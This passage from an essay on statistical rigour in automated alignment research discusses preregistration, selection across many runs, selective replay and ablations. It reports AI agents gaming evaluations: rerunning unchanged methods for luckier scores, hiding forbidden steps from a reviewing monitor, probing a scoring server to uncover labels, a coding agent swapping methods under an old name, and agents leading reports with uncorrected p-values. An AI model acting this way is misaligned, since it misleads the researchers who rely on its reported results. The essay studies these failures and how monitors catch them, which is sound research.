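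Rubin seems right that an adjustable plan has no exact error rate, but such a plan can still be useful. In the *t*-test example, each of the two tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, so the combined rate can't exceed 10%, and it is probably much lower because the tests usually agree. A reader who has the original plan can also check whether the conclusion survives the original analysis. The objection is strongest when the possible changes are too open-ended to list. Even then, AARs could reduce the problem by putting the rules for changing tests into code and running the whole procedure on thousands of simulated datasets with no real effect.

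Rubin also warns that a preregistered prediction can get undeserved credit if it was a lucky guess. Agents can register hundreds of predictions in a weekend, and some of those will come true by luck.

### The August 2026 study and its frozen papers

Chen and colleagues built something close to preregistration into the 48-hour research loop described earlier. Their AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten alignment failures and produced 1,601 methods. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A rise from 60 to 64 out of 100, for example, would close 4 of the 40 missing points, or 10%. For each failure, the evaluator combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

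| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
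| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Before training a model, the agent had to write a "results-free" mini-paper describing the method and why it should work. The system then froze the text and attached it unchanged to the result so that, in the researchers' words, "a finding cannot be rationalized after the fact". One monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the mini-paper left out something needed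 to repeat the run. Any change to the code required new approval.

The agents never saw the held-out benchmarks. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If each comparison had been a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand attempts. These methods also beat the untrained model in almost all automated audits, in which another AI holds a conversation designed to provoke the failure. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

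This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behavior. It is also unlikely that just any half-hour of training would have had the same effect, at least for deception, where one of the worst methods on the leaderboard received an audit score of 8.1 (10 is worst), compared with 7.5 for the untrained model.

But a narrow method can easily pass a held-out test for prompt injection. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues let a team improve only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one. On two benchmarks that the team normally also had to improve, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

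The check that training had not damaged other abilities was fairly weak too. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With 200 test prompts, a method generally passed unless its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

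After the runs, another monitor searched the full traces for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format or hidden a forbidden step from the reviewer. One of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

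### What freezing a method tests

An appendix to the study lists the sections the mini-paper must have, including a motivation, related work, the training objective, the data and the settings. The agent does not have to say in any of them which result would show that its proposed mechanism is wrong. The abstract may briefly say why the agent expects the method to work, but it must contain "no claimed outcome". In the example Chen and colleagues print, the agent expects its training against sycophancy to carry over to new questions. The agent gives no number, and a success would fit several other mechanisms equally well.

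Freezing the paper establishes that the explanation came before its own score. The agent can't quietly replace a failed idea with a better one, and it can't choose a more flattering analysis because a separate program does the scoring. These safeguards protect the claim that a particular method raised the score, but they do much less to protect the explanation of why it did, because the agent never has to say what would count against that explanation.

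The protection also applies to only one method at a time. Before writing each new mini-paper, the agent reads the leaderboard and the other agents' results. By the hundredth attempt, its explanation may be closely fitted to the results of the first 99, all scored on the same benchmarks. The agents' ideas were also not very independent. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic recipe, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

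This leaves the mini-paper's explanation of the winning method for deception untested. The method trains the model on pairs of passages that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to continue the true passage and correct the false one. According to the mini-paper, this "forces" the trained part of the model to respond to whether the statement is true. But the statements come from a fixed list of 50 facts about things like capitals and currencies, and the agent made the false ones by a fixed rule. The model might instead have learned which statements on the list to correct, or become more inclined to contradict people.

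The held-out benchmark, the audits and the tests on the larger model all measure whether deception fell, which could happen under any of these explanations. A better test would present true and false statements from outside the list and count how often the model wrongly "corrects" a true one. If the agent's explanation is right, that number should stay low. The best human proposal for the same failure includes such a check to choose between versions of the trained model.

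Chen and colleagues are more careful with explanations of their own. Methods in the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the deception audit as the winner, scoring 5.4 against its 5.7. The researchers offer three possible reasons: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, small models may be unable to get much safer, or progress may be steady but too slow to detect. They came up with all three after seeing the result, and they say they have not run the experiments that would distinguish between them. They call the matter "a question rather than a result".

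### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. This is hard to guarantee when the data come from a language model, because a researcher can run the model as often as they like, try analyses until one gives the desired answer (*p-hacking*), and then register that analysis.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the analysis on the first eligible model released after registration counts. Because that model is not yet available outside its developer when the researcher registers the plan, outside researchers cannot tune their prompts to it.

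They tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day should be picked about half the time. A combination of model and settings counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Across 20 models and 11 settings, 17 of 23 hacks in the first task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the second (72.7%) failed on the next model.

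The researchers also preregistered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. Six days later, Grok 4.20 became the first eligible model, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. That is encouraging, but with only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

In the diary experiment, a model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time. So even if the settings had no effect, about 69% of the apparent hacks would disappear on the next model, which is close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. The protocol is partly meant to remove lucky results, so this isn't a fault. But the result is only weak evidence of how well the protocol would stop a prompt that pushes every model hard in the same direction.

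Waiting for a new model without registering anything would not be enough, because the researcher could search for a hack on that model too. Four of the six models released after the preregistration had at least one such hack. A researcher could also register many analyses in private and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that this is a problem for all preregistration, and that some registries block near-duplicates or make every entry public after a delay. The protocol seems to lose little sensitivity. When the researchers built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait for an eligible release was about ten days.

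The study covers analyses in which a language model labels data, not methods for training models. An AAR could adapt the idea by freezing its honesty data and a numerical prediction, then training the next small model a company releases. This would be a stronger test than trying the data on a larger model that already exists. But it would not show why the data work, because data that make one model more evasive may well do the same to the next.

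### A failed detector and the explanation of its failure

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) set up six language-model agents to take machine-learning projects from idea to paper, with a separate coding agent to run the experiments. Three of the four projects failed. In one of the failures, the agents tested a planning method in a game so easy that both it and the baseline almost never lost, so the experiment could not have shown a difference. When training proved too slow, the coding agent also replaced the method with a simpler one but kept the old name. The monitor in Anthropic's study checks for this kind of mismatch.

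The fourth project tried to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. The agents proposed giving a model the same prompt several times and grouping its answers by meaning. A jailbreak should create a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow instructions, so the model should refuse in some answers and comply in others. Semantic entropy measures this variation.

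The original hypotheses were risky. One was that the detector would beat a simpler measure of consistency by at least 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Another was that it would score above 0.85 at telling harmful prompts from ones that were merely difficult. The detector failed, and an agent responsible for revisions turned the project into a study of why. The resulting paper reports that the detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks. It attributes this mainly to a "Consistency Confound," in which well-aligned models refuse in nearly the same words every time and the detector wrongly treats this consistency as a sign that the prompt is safe. A conference for papers with AI first authors accepted the paper, and one AI reviewer praised its "mechanistic understanding" of the failure.

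This isn't HARKing, at least judging by the abstract, which states the original idea and reports that it failed. The claim that this version of the detector works badly is also well supported, because the agents had committed themselves to the claim that it would work well.

The agents fitted the new explanation to a result they already had, but they did turn it into further hypotheses. The most direct was that more than 80% of the missed jailbreaks would show the confound, which they defined as a high rate of duplicate answers and at most two groups of meanings. The abstract gives a range of 73% to 97%. If the 80% threshold applied to each model and benchmark separately, at least one result fell short of it. That would count slightly in favor of the hypothesis as a test, because it shows that the prediction could fail.

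Part of the prediction was almost certain to hold whatever the cause, though. The detector misses a jailbreak when the answers vary little in meaning, and such answers usually form only one or two groups. The duplicate rate is more informative because it helps rule out the possibility that the detector was grouping very different answers together. But a model that *complied* in nearly the same words every time would also produce many duplicates and few groups. To tell consistent refusal from consistent compliance, someone would have to count how many of the missed cases were refusals. If nearly all were, the detector may not have missed much that mattered, since the model had already turned those requests down.

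Two other revised hypotheses were riskier. The agents predicted that rewording the prompts would hurt the detector more than its rivals, by disrupting memorized refusals, and that the detector would do worse on a 72-billion-parameter model than on smaller ones. The abstract includes no result for rewording. It reports that stronger alignment makes answers more predictable, but comparing large and small models can't establish this on its own, because they differ in much more than alignment.

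It also matters whether the evidence was use-novel, meaning that it was not used to form the hypothesis. The agents had already seen the detector fail on at least one benchmark when they revised their hypotheses, and Trehan and Chopra do not say whether they collected new answers to test the revised ones. If they reused the old answers, the claim that the detector would lose to simpler methods on that benchmark was not a prediction. The duplicate rate could still be use-novel if no agent had looked at it before choosing the explanation.

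## Choosing the best of many runs

An AAR can freeze its explanation before every run, report every number correctly, and still mislead readers by trying twenty methods and reporting only the best. This is *selection*, which means choosing which run, analysis or result to report after seeing how each came out. Anyone who scores the reported model on the same questions will get the same score. But to judge what that score is evidence for, readers need to know how easily useless methods would have produced a similar one, which depends on the nineteen unreported runs.

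### The best of twenty

In the running example, the standard error is 2 points, so a single run with useless data would gain 4 points or more about 2% of the time. That is why the claim "the gain is above 0" had a severity of 0.98.

Now suppose the agent trained models on 20 different data mixes, none of which has any effect, and reported the best. The chance that one useless mix shows a gain below 4 points is 0.977. The chance that all 20 do is 0.977²⁰, or about 0.63. So the best of the 20 will show a gain of 4 points or more about 37% of the time, and the severity for the claim "above 0" falls from 0.98 to 0.63.

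In general, if the agent reports the best of *k* independent runs, the formula from the earlier section becomes

SEV(gain > *g*) = Φ((*d* − *g*) / *s*)^*k*

For the claim "the gain is above 2", severity falls from 0.84 to 0.03. The table gives the figures for "the gain is above 0", again with a standard error of 2 points.

| Useless methods tried | Chance that the best gains 4 or more | Severity of "above 0" after a gain of 4 | Average gain of the best | Gain needed for a severity of 0.98 |
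|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.98 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.89 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 37% | 0.63 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 150 | 97% | 0.03 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

If 150 scores differ only by noise, the highest will be, on average, a little over 2.6 standard errors above the mean. An agent that tries 150 useless data mixes should therefore expect at least one to seem to add more than 5 points.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. If the agent compares all 20 models with a single score for the original model, an unluckily low baseline makes all 20 look better. When that shared baseline accounts for half the variance of each gain, the 37% falls to about 20%. Twenty near-copies of one method also amount to fewer than 20 independent attempts.

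Even choosing between two results requires a correction. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, Mayo and Cox consider a researcher who compares two treatments without knowing which should do better. The researcher is in effect running two tests, one in each direction, and reporting the more favorable. Mayo and Cox therefore double the smaller *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference. In the honesty example, doubling turns 2.3% into 4.6%, the "one time in 22" from the first section.

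Picking the highest score is still a sensible way to find a good method, even though that score tends to overstate the method's gain. Suppose the mixes' true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise. The highest-scoring of 20 mixes will then show a gain of about 5.3 points on average, and about half of that will be real.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes the notes of an agent that nearly made this mistake while fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. The model scored 0.473 before fine-tuning, and one fine-tuned version scored 0.52 on a quick test with 50 prompts. The standard error was 0.07, so chance could easily explain the gain. The gain disappeared when the agent used all 541 prompts, which reduced the standard error to 0.021, and the agent concluded that its training recipe was the problem.

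*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search. A coding agent had to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from that model's results on 32 of them. It developed its methods on results from six models, fitting each method to five and checking it on the sixth. Over 34 methods, the average error in these checks fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One model is a small test, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over beyond the first six.

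### The April 2026 weak-to-strong study

The best-known success of AARs came from a set-up that allowed a lot of selection. Wen and colleagues had agents work on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker. The weak teacher stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to say which of two chat answers people preferred. The researchers measured success by *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

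PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − teacher's score)

The "best possible" student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the best possible student 80%, and the actual student 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

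The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose among methods. Some agents exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the highest PGR, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

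The agents also used the server to discover correct answers. For each of the five examples it was least sure about, an agent would change only that prediction and see whether the PGR went up.

Other tricks exploited the datasets. On a mathematics task, where the model had to judge whether an answer was right, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups tended to be right. They also ran the code. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the set-up, agents found new tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

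Luck probably explains little of the 0.97. Suppose the gap between teacher and best possible student is 20 points and the standard error of a student's score is 1 point. The standard error of the PGR is then 0.05, and the best of 150 useless variations would appear to add about 0.13. The actual increase over the human result was 0.74. Repeated seed picking could add more, because each generation starts from the last one's lucky results. Still, selection gives more reason to doubt the exact figure than to doubt that the agents improved on the baseline.

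The comparison with humans is less reliable. The human figure comes from two people tuning four existing methods for a week, which is a much smaller search than 800 hours with unlimited scoring. The system beat that baseline, but we can't tell from the study how people would have done with the same number of attempts.

### Harder tests of the winning methods

The researchers then tried two methods that the agents had found on the chat data on mathematics and coding. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses.

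This is much better evidence than the original score. The agents had not chosen these methods for their results on mathematics or coding, so lucky seeds and quirks of the chat data would have done little to raise their scores there. The adjustable settings left some room for selection, though probably not enough to produce a 0.94. The difference between the two methods also shows that a high score on the original data was a poor predictor of transfer.

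In a production trial, Wen and colleagues adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. Their best configuration gained only 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary and the technical report by Wen and colleagues differ on which method this trial tested. The summary describes it as the agents' most effective method. According to the technical report, it was a method that estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and trains the student on corrected labels. That method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. If the technical report is right, the trial tested a good method, but not the one that produced the headline result of 0.97.

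A gain within the noise doesn't prove that the method is useless either. Without a standard error, a reader can't tell which sizes of improvement the trial ruled out. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely by asking only for a one-token choice between A and B. They had not tried the richer alternatives, so their explanation is a plausible story of the kind discussed in the previous section, and it would be easy to test.

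### Why the out-of-distribution data missed the shortcuts

The test data had included an *out-of-distribution* part from the start, meaning examples that differ systematically from the training data. For mathematics, the training problems came from a large general collection and the out-of-distribution problems from a well-known competition. For coding, the out-of-distribution problems were harder. Researchers often use such data to catch methods that have only learned the quirks of one dataset.

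Yet Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts on both tasks carried over. On harder problems, the most common answer is still usually right, and an agent can still run the code. An out-of-distribution test is severe only against shortcuts that the particular change in distribution would break.

The same thing could happen in the honesty example. A second benchmark with new topics but the same scoring rule would still reward evasion.

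The out-of-distribution results also counted toward the score the agents were trying to raise, so the agents could select for them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did when they moved from chat to mathematics and coding.

### Significant results from data with no effects

Selection by agents is easiest to measure when researchers know there is nothing to find. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an invented employment program. Each had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked four agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" that the team running the program could use "to motivate its next study".

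| Agent | Reports led by a significant result | Median number of tests the agent counted | Significant reports with a corrected *p*-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 10% |

The individual tests were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new simulated data, again with no effects in it, they were significant 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The problem was the choice of analysis. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time. Agents could also choose subgroups and control variables.

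The request for a compelling finding encouraged this behavior, so the percentages do not apply to agents in general. But an AAR whose task is to raise a score is under similar pressure.

Three of the four agents tried to correct for their searching in nearly all their significant results, usually by using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests they had run. But the *p*-value they returned as the main finding was never the corrected one, and anyone who read only the opening of the report would usually miss the correction too.

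A deeper problem is that correcting for the number of tests is only guaranteed to work if the list of tests is fixed beforehand and includes every test the agent might have reported had the data been different. Agents count only the tests they happened to run. In an analysis of a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer significant. When it repeated the analysis on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of these reruns it reported an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the original list was too short for the correction to be valid.

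### Selective replay, step by step

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different correction, which uses the fact that researchers can reset an agent and run it again. Instead of counting what the agent tried, *selective replay* measures how much its choice of analysis depends on getting a good result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with its code and a *p*-value, *u*.
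2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each.
3. They sort the subsamples into favorable ones, where this analysis gives a *p*-value of *u* or less, and unfavorable ones, where it gives a larger value.
4. They give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one subsample, and repeat this for many subsamples of both kinds.
5. They record how often the new copies choose the same analysis as the original.

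The original *p*-value needs no correction if the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favorable and unfavorable subsamples, because its choice then doesn't depend on whether the result looks good. If it chooses the analysis mostly on favorable subsamples, the *p*-value has to be adjusted upward.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Let S be the event that the agent selects this analysis. The reader wants the probability of a *p*-value of *u* or less, given that the agent selected it:

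P(*p* ≤ *u*, given S) = P(*p* ≤ *u*) × P(S, given *p* ≤ *u*) / P(S)

If there is no effect and the test is sound, P(*p* ≤ *u*) is simply *u*. The corrected *p*-value is therefore *u* × λ, where

λ = P(S, given *p* ≤ *u*) / P(S)

This *selection multiplier* is the rate at which the agent selects the analysis when it looks at least this good, divided by the overall selection rate. Let *a* be the selection rate on favorable subsamples and *b* the rate on unfavorable ones. Without an effect, a share *u* of datasets would be favorable, so the overall selection rate would be P(S) = *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*.

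In one of their applications, GPT-6-Luna looked for a link between immigration and public support for welfare in survey data from 46 countries. It ran the same regression for six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because, according to its log, "it has the clearest negative estimate". The *p*-value was 0.0123. The researchers then ran 1,000 replays on subsamples of 16 countries. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable cases and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones, so *a* = 0.158 and *b* = 0.064.

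P(S) = 0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 ≈ 0.0652

λ = 0.158 / 0.0652 ≈ 2.42

The corrected *p*-value is 0.0123 × 2.42, or about 0.030. The result is weaker than it looked but still significant at the 5% level. Multiplying by six, the number of regressions, would have given 0.074.

In the simulations, selective replay with 640 replays per dataset reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, but it also made real effects harder to detect. When the invented program really raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, it detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance. For a larger effect, the detection rates were 87.9% and 99%.

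It also depends on several assumptions:

- The researcher wrote the prompt without seeing the data and did not change it in response to the results.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, that researchers can subsample.
- The test would have been valid if the agent had fixed it in advance.
- The agent implements and describes its analysis accurately, and can tell whether two analyses are the same.
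- The multiplier from the smaller samples is not too low for the full dataset.
- The agent chooses the analysis often enough for replays to measure the rate.

The last one is a restriction because in 19 of 99 simulated trials, none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis, so the method could not give an estimate. This is more likely on open-ended tasks because the agent has more analyses to choose from.

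### From datasets to training runs

Selective replay seems unlikely to work for an AAR's search for training methods. Cost alone is a serious obstacle. Gunsilius and colleagues used at least 240 replays per result in their simulations with real agents, and repeating the whole $18,000 weak-to-strong project 240 times would cost more than $4 million.

Training also adds luck that subsampling does not reproduce. In the honesty example, researchers could easily recalculate the gain on subsets of the 1,200 test questions, but the trained model would stay the same, along with any advantage its seed gave it. To test the *method*, they would have to retrain the model for each subsample. And an agent that can invent any data mix may never choose the same one twice.

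The technique could still help at a later stage, when an AAR has trained its models and saved all their answers, and has to choose which benchmark, subgroup or metric to put at the top of its report. This choice is much like choosing a regression, and replaying it alone would take little compute.

An AAR can usually account for the search itself more simply, by retraining its chosen method with new seeds and testing it on new questions. Economists can't repeat a survey from 1992, so they have to make the best of the data they have.

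### Evidence that selection does less damage

Not every agent that can choose among analyses abuses that choice. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" in the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00, which showed no sign of selection. The model generally refused to lead with the smallest *p*-value. But it also reported significant results in 74% of the trials with no effects, so good behavior on one task is weak evidence of good behavior on another.

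In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased prompt would bias the agents' results. They gave Claude Code and Codex a question about immigration and welfare that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied, and ran each agent 20 times. They then repeated the runs with a prompt describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies.

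The agents' methods shifted. For example, Claude Code used more countries and Codex built more elaborate models, though none of these individual changes was statistically detectable. The average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Human teams with anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

This is evidence that agents don't automatically produce results that match the user's beliefs. It is weaker evidence against selection, because the average covers every model an agent ran. An agent can run 50 regressions and present the most striking one as its main result without changing the average.

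In a further experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, but the share of runs in which it declared support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, that second share rose from 15% to 25%, which could be chance. When Claude Code declared support, it had seldom relaxed a rule it had written down. More often, it had written no rule for what would count as support.

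Gunsilius and colleagues found a similar separation. They repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which pro- and anti-immigration personas had produced opposite results. The difference appeared again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna was also the agent that found a significant effect in 98% of the trials where none existed. A model whose results don't depend on the user's politics can apparently still be strongly biased toward significant results.

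Evidence from machine learning itself is more reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents search for good models on eight datasets. They then condensed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 64 tokens (a few dozen words) and gave it to a fresh "reproducer" agent that had the training data but not the validation data. A prompt that short can describe a strategy but has little room for the quirks of a validation set. The reproducers largely matched the original performance, which suggests that most of the gains were real.

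The result changed when the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These advantages disappeared when a reproducer tried to recreate them. As a detector, this reproduction check caught every such case and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones.

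This is reassuring for ordinary searches with large validation sets. But the validation sets in the study mostly had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while the benchmarks in the August 2026 alignment study averaged about 200 questions. With so few questions, luck contributes more to the highest score.

*AIRA_2* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments on machine-learning competitions, agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. This gap somewhat overstates the harm from using validation scores, because choosing by test score also takes advantage of luck on the test. But it shows that agents often chose the wrong entry when they relied on their own scores.

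### Comparing the remedies

A limit on submissions has to be very strict to work. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the hacks only at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any more practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. Even 20 attempts give a useless method a 37% chance of a 4-point gain, as the earlier table shows. An agent can also rerun an unchanged method within any cap, as some did in the August 2026 study.

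Researchers can instead limit what each submission reveals. In another experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the agent learned only whether its new model had beaten the previous best. This "ladder" worked at least as well as giving the agent the full score. Because the agent could have seen only a limited number of yes-or-no sequences, researchers can also calculate how far the validation result could be from the truth. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the last. With 1,200 honesty questions, the same formula gives margins of 4.8 and 9.6 points, too wide to confirm a 4-point gain.

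Reporting every run takes almost no extra work, because the trace already contains them all. It lets a reader see whether a gain of 4 points came from one attempt or the best of 150. If the runs used the same method with different seeds, the reader can also average them, which gives a far better estimate of the method's performance than the maximum does. One of the methods in the weak-to-strong study did something similar by combining the predictions of 16 seeds instead of keeping the best one.

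But readers can't tell from a full list how many *independent* attempts it contains, or what the agent would have tried if the early results had been different. The list can also be very long, as it would be for the Arcadia Impact runs described earlier.

Selective replay estimates what the agent would have done, but it requires hundreds of reruns and loses some sensitivity. It makes most sense when the data are irreplaceable and the agent's work is easy to repeat. It does not protect against shortcuts. If every replay exploits the same flaw in a benchmark, the multiplier will be close to 1 and the conclusion will still be wrong.

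A fresh held-out test is usually the best choice for training methods. The number of earlier attempts doesn't matter, as long as the agent chooses one method, tests it once, and reports the result whatever it is. The design in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) is a good example. After a first study in which agents could have memorized the evaluation set, the researchers set aside 107 recordings of Quran recitation and let the agents work only on the other 151. They fixed three hypotheses before the runs and scored the final programs themselves.

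The test has to be fresh in the ways that matter for the claim. If only the questions are new, the winning run may still owe its score to a lucky seed. In the honesty example, the agent should retrain both the winning data mix and the old one with perhaps five new seeds each, then score all ten models on new questions. At half an hour per run, this takes five hours on one graphics processor, half as long as the 20 runs that found the winner.

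## Ablations: finding which part of a method causes the gain

Retraining with new seeds and scoring on new questions can show that the AAR's data mix really raises the honesty score, but not which texts in the mix are responsible. To find out, the agent can run an ablation. (Researchers also use the word for switching off components inside a trained network, which is a different kind of experiment.)

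Suppose the AAR claims that the gain depends on texts in which speakers admit mistakes. It swaps those texts for ordinary ones and retrains the model. If the score stays at 64, the claim is wrong. If the score falls to 60, the claim has passed a fairly severe test, because removing useless texts would rarely lower the score that much.

Even a clear drop after removing the texts shows only that they cause the gain, not why. They might work because the speakers admit mistakes, or because the texts are in the first person or unusually careful in tone. The score also doesn't distinguish candour from evasion.

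### The norm and its limits

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that too many papers propose several changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes only one of the changes improved the results. They cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements credited to new network designs actually came from better tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. With equally careful tuning, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, points out that presenting a benchmark win as research implies that the paper's innovation has something to do with the win, which an ablation can test.

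Lipton and Steinhardt also warned that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and that it can require too much computing power. It isn't necessary because there are other ways to learn what is going on. For example, a close look at one reading-comprehension benchmark showed that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions.

Ablation can show that part of a method helps, but not why it helps. For example, batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network, and its inventors explained its benefit with a theory about "internal covariate shift". Later work repeated the theory as fact, but Lipton and Steinhardt cite research suggesting that it may be wrong.

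Conferences state the requirement in general terms. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported and its methods appropriate. It also asks, in its *paper information checklist*, that claims match the theoretical and experimental results. Neither guideline prescribes a particular experiment, so much is left to the reviewers' judgment.

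Reviewers do ask for ablations. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) examined about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 submissions to ICLR, another large conference, from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Using an automatic filter, they found concrete suggestions for new ablations in the reviews of about a quarter of the submissions. They sampled 50 of these papers and judged the suggestions valid in 41.

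### Two cases that fool a one-at-a-time ablation

Ablations usually change one thing at a time. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models design experiments, calls for a "fair, single-variable strategy". This is often good practice, but it can give the wrong answer when parts of a method depend on each other.

Suppose the AAR's data mix has two new ingredients: *admissions*, in which speakers admit mistakes, and *doubts*, in which speakers say they are unsure. The old mix scores 60 and the full new mix scores 64. The table shows three possible explanations for the 4-point gain, ignoring chance errors for now.

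| | Neither | Admissions only | Doubts only | Both | Drop when either is removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 60 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0 | −4 |
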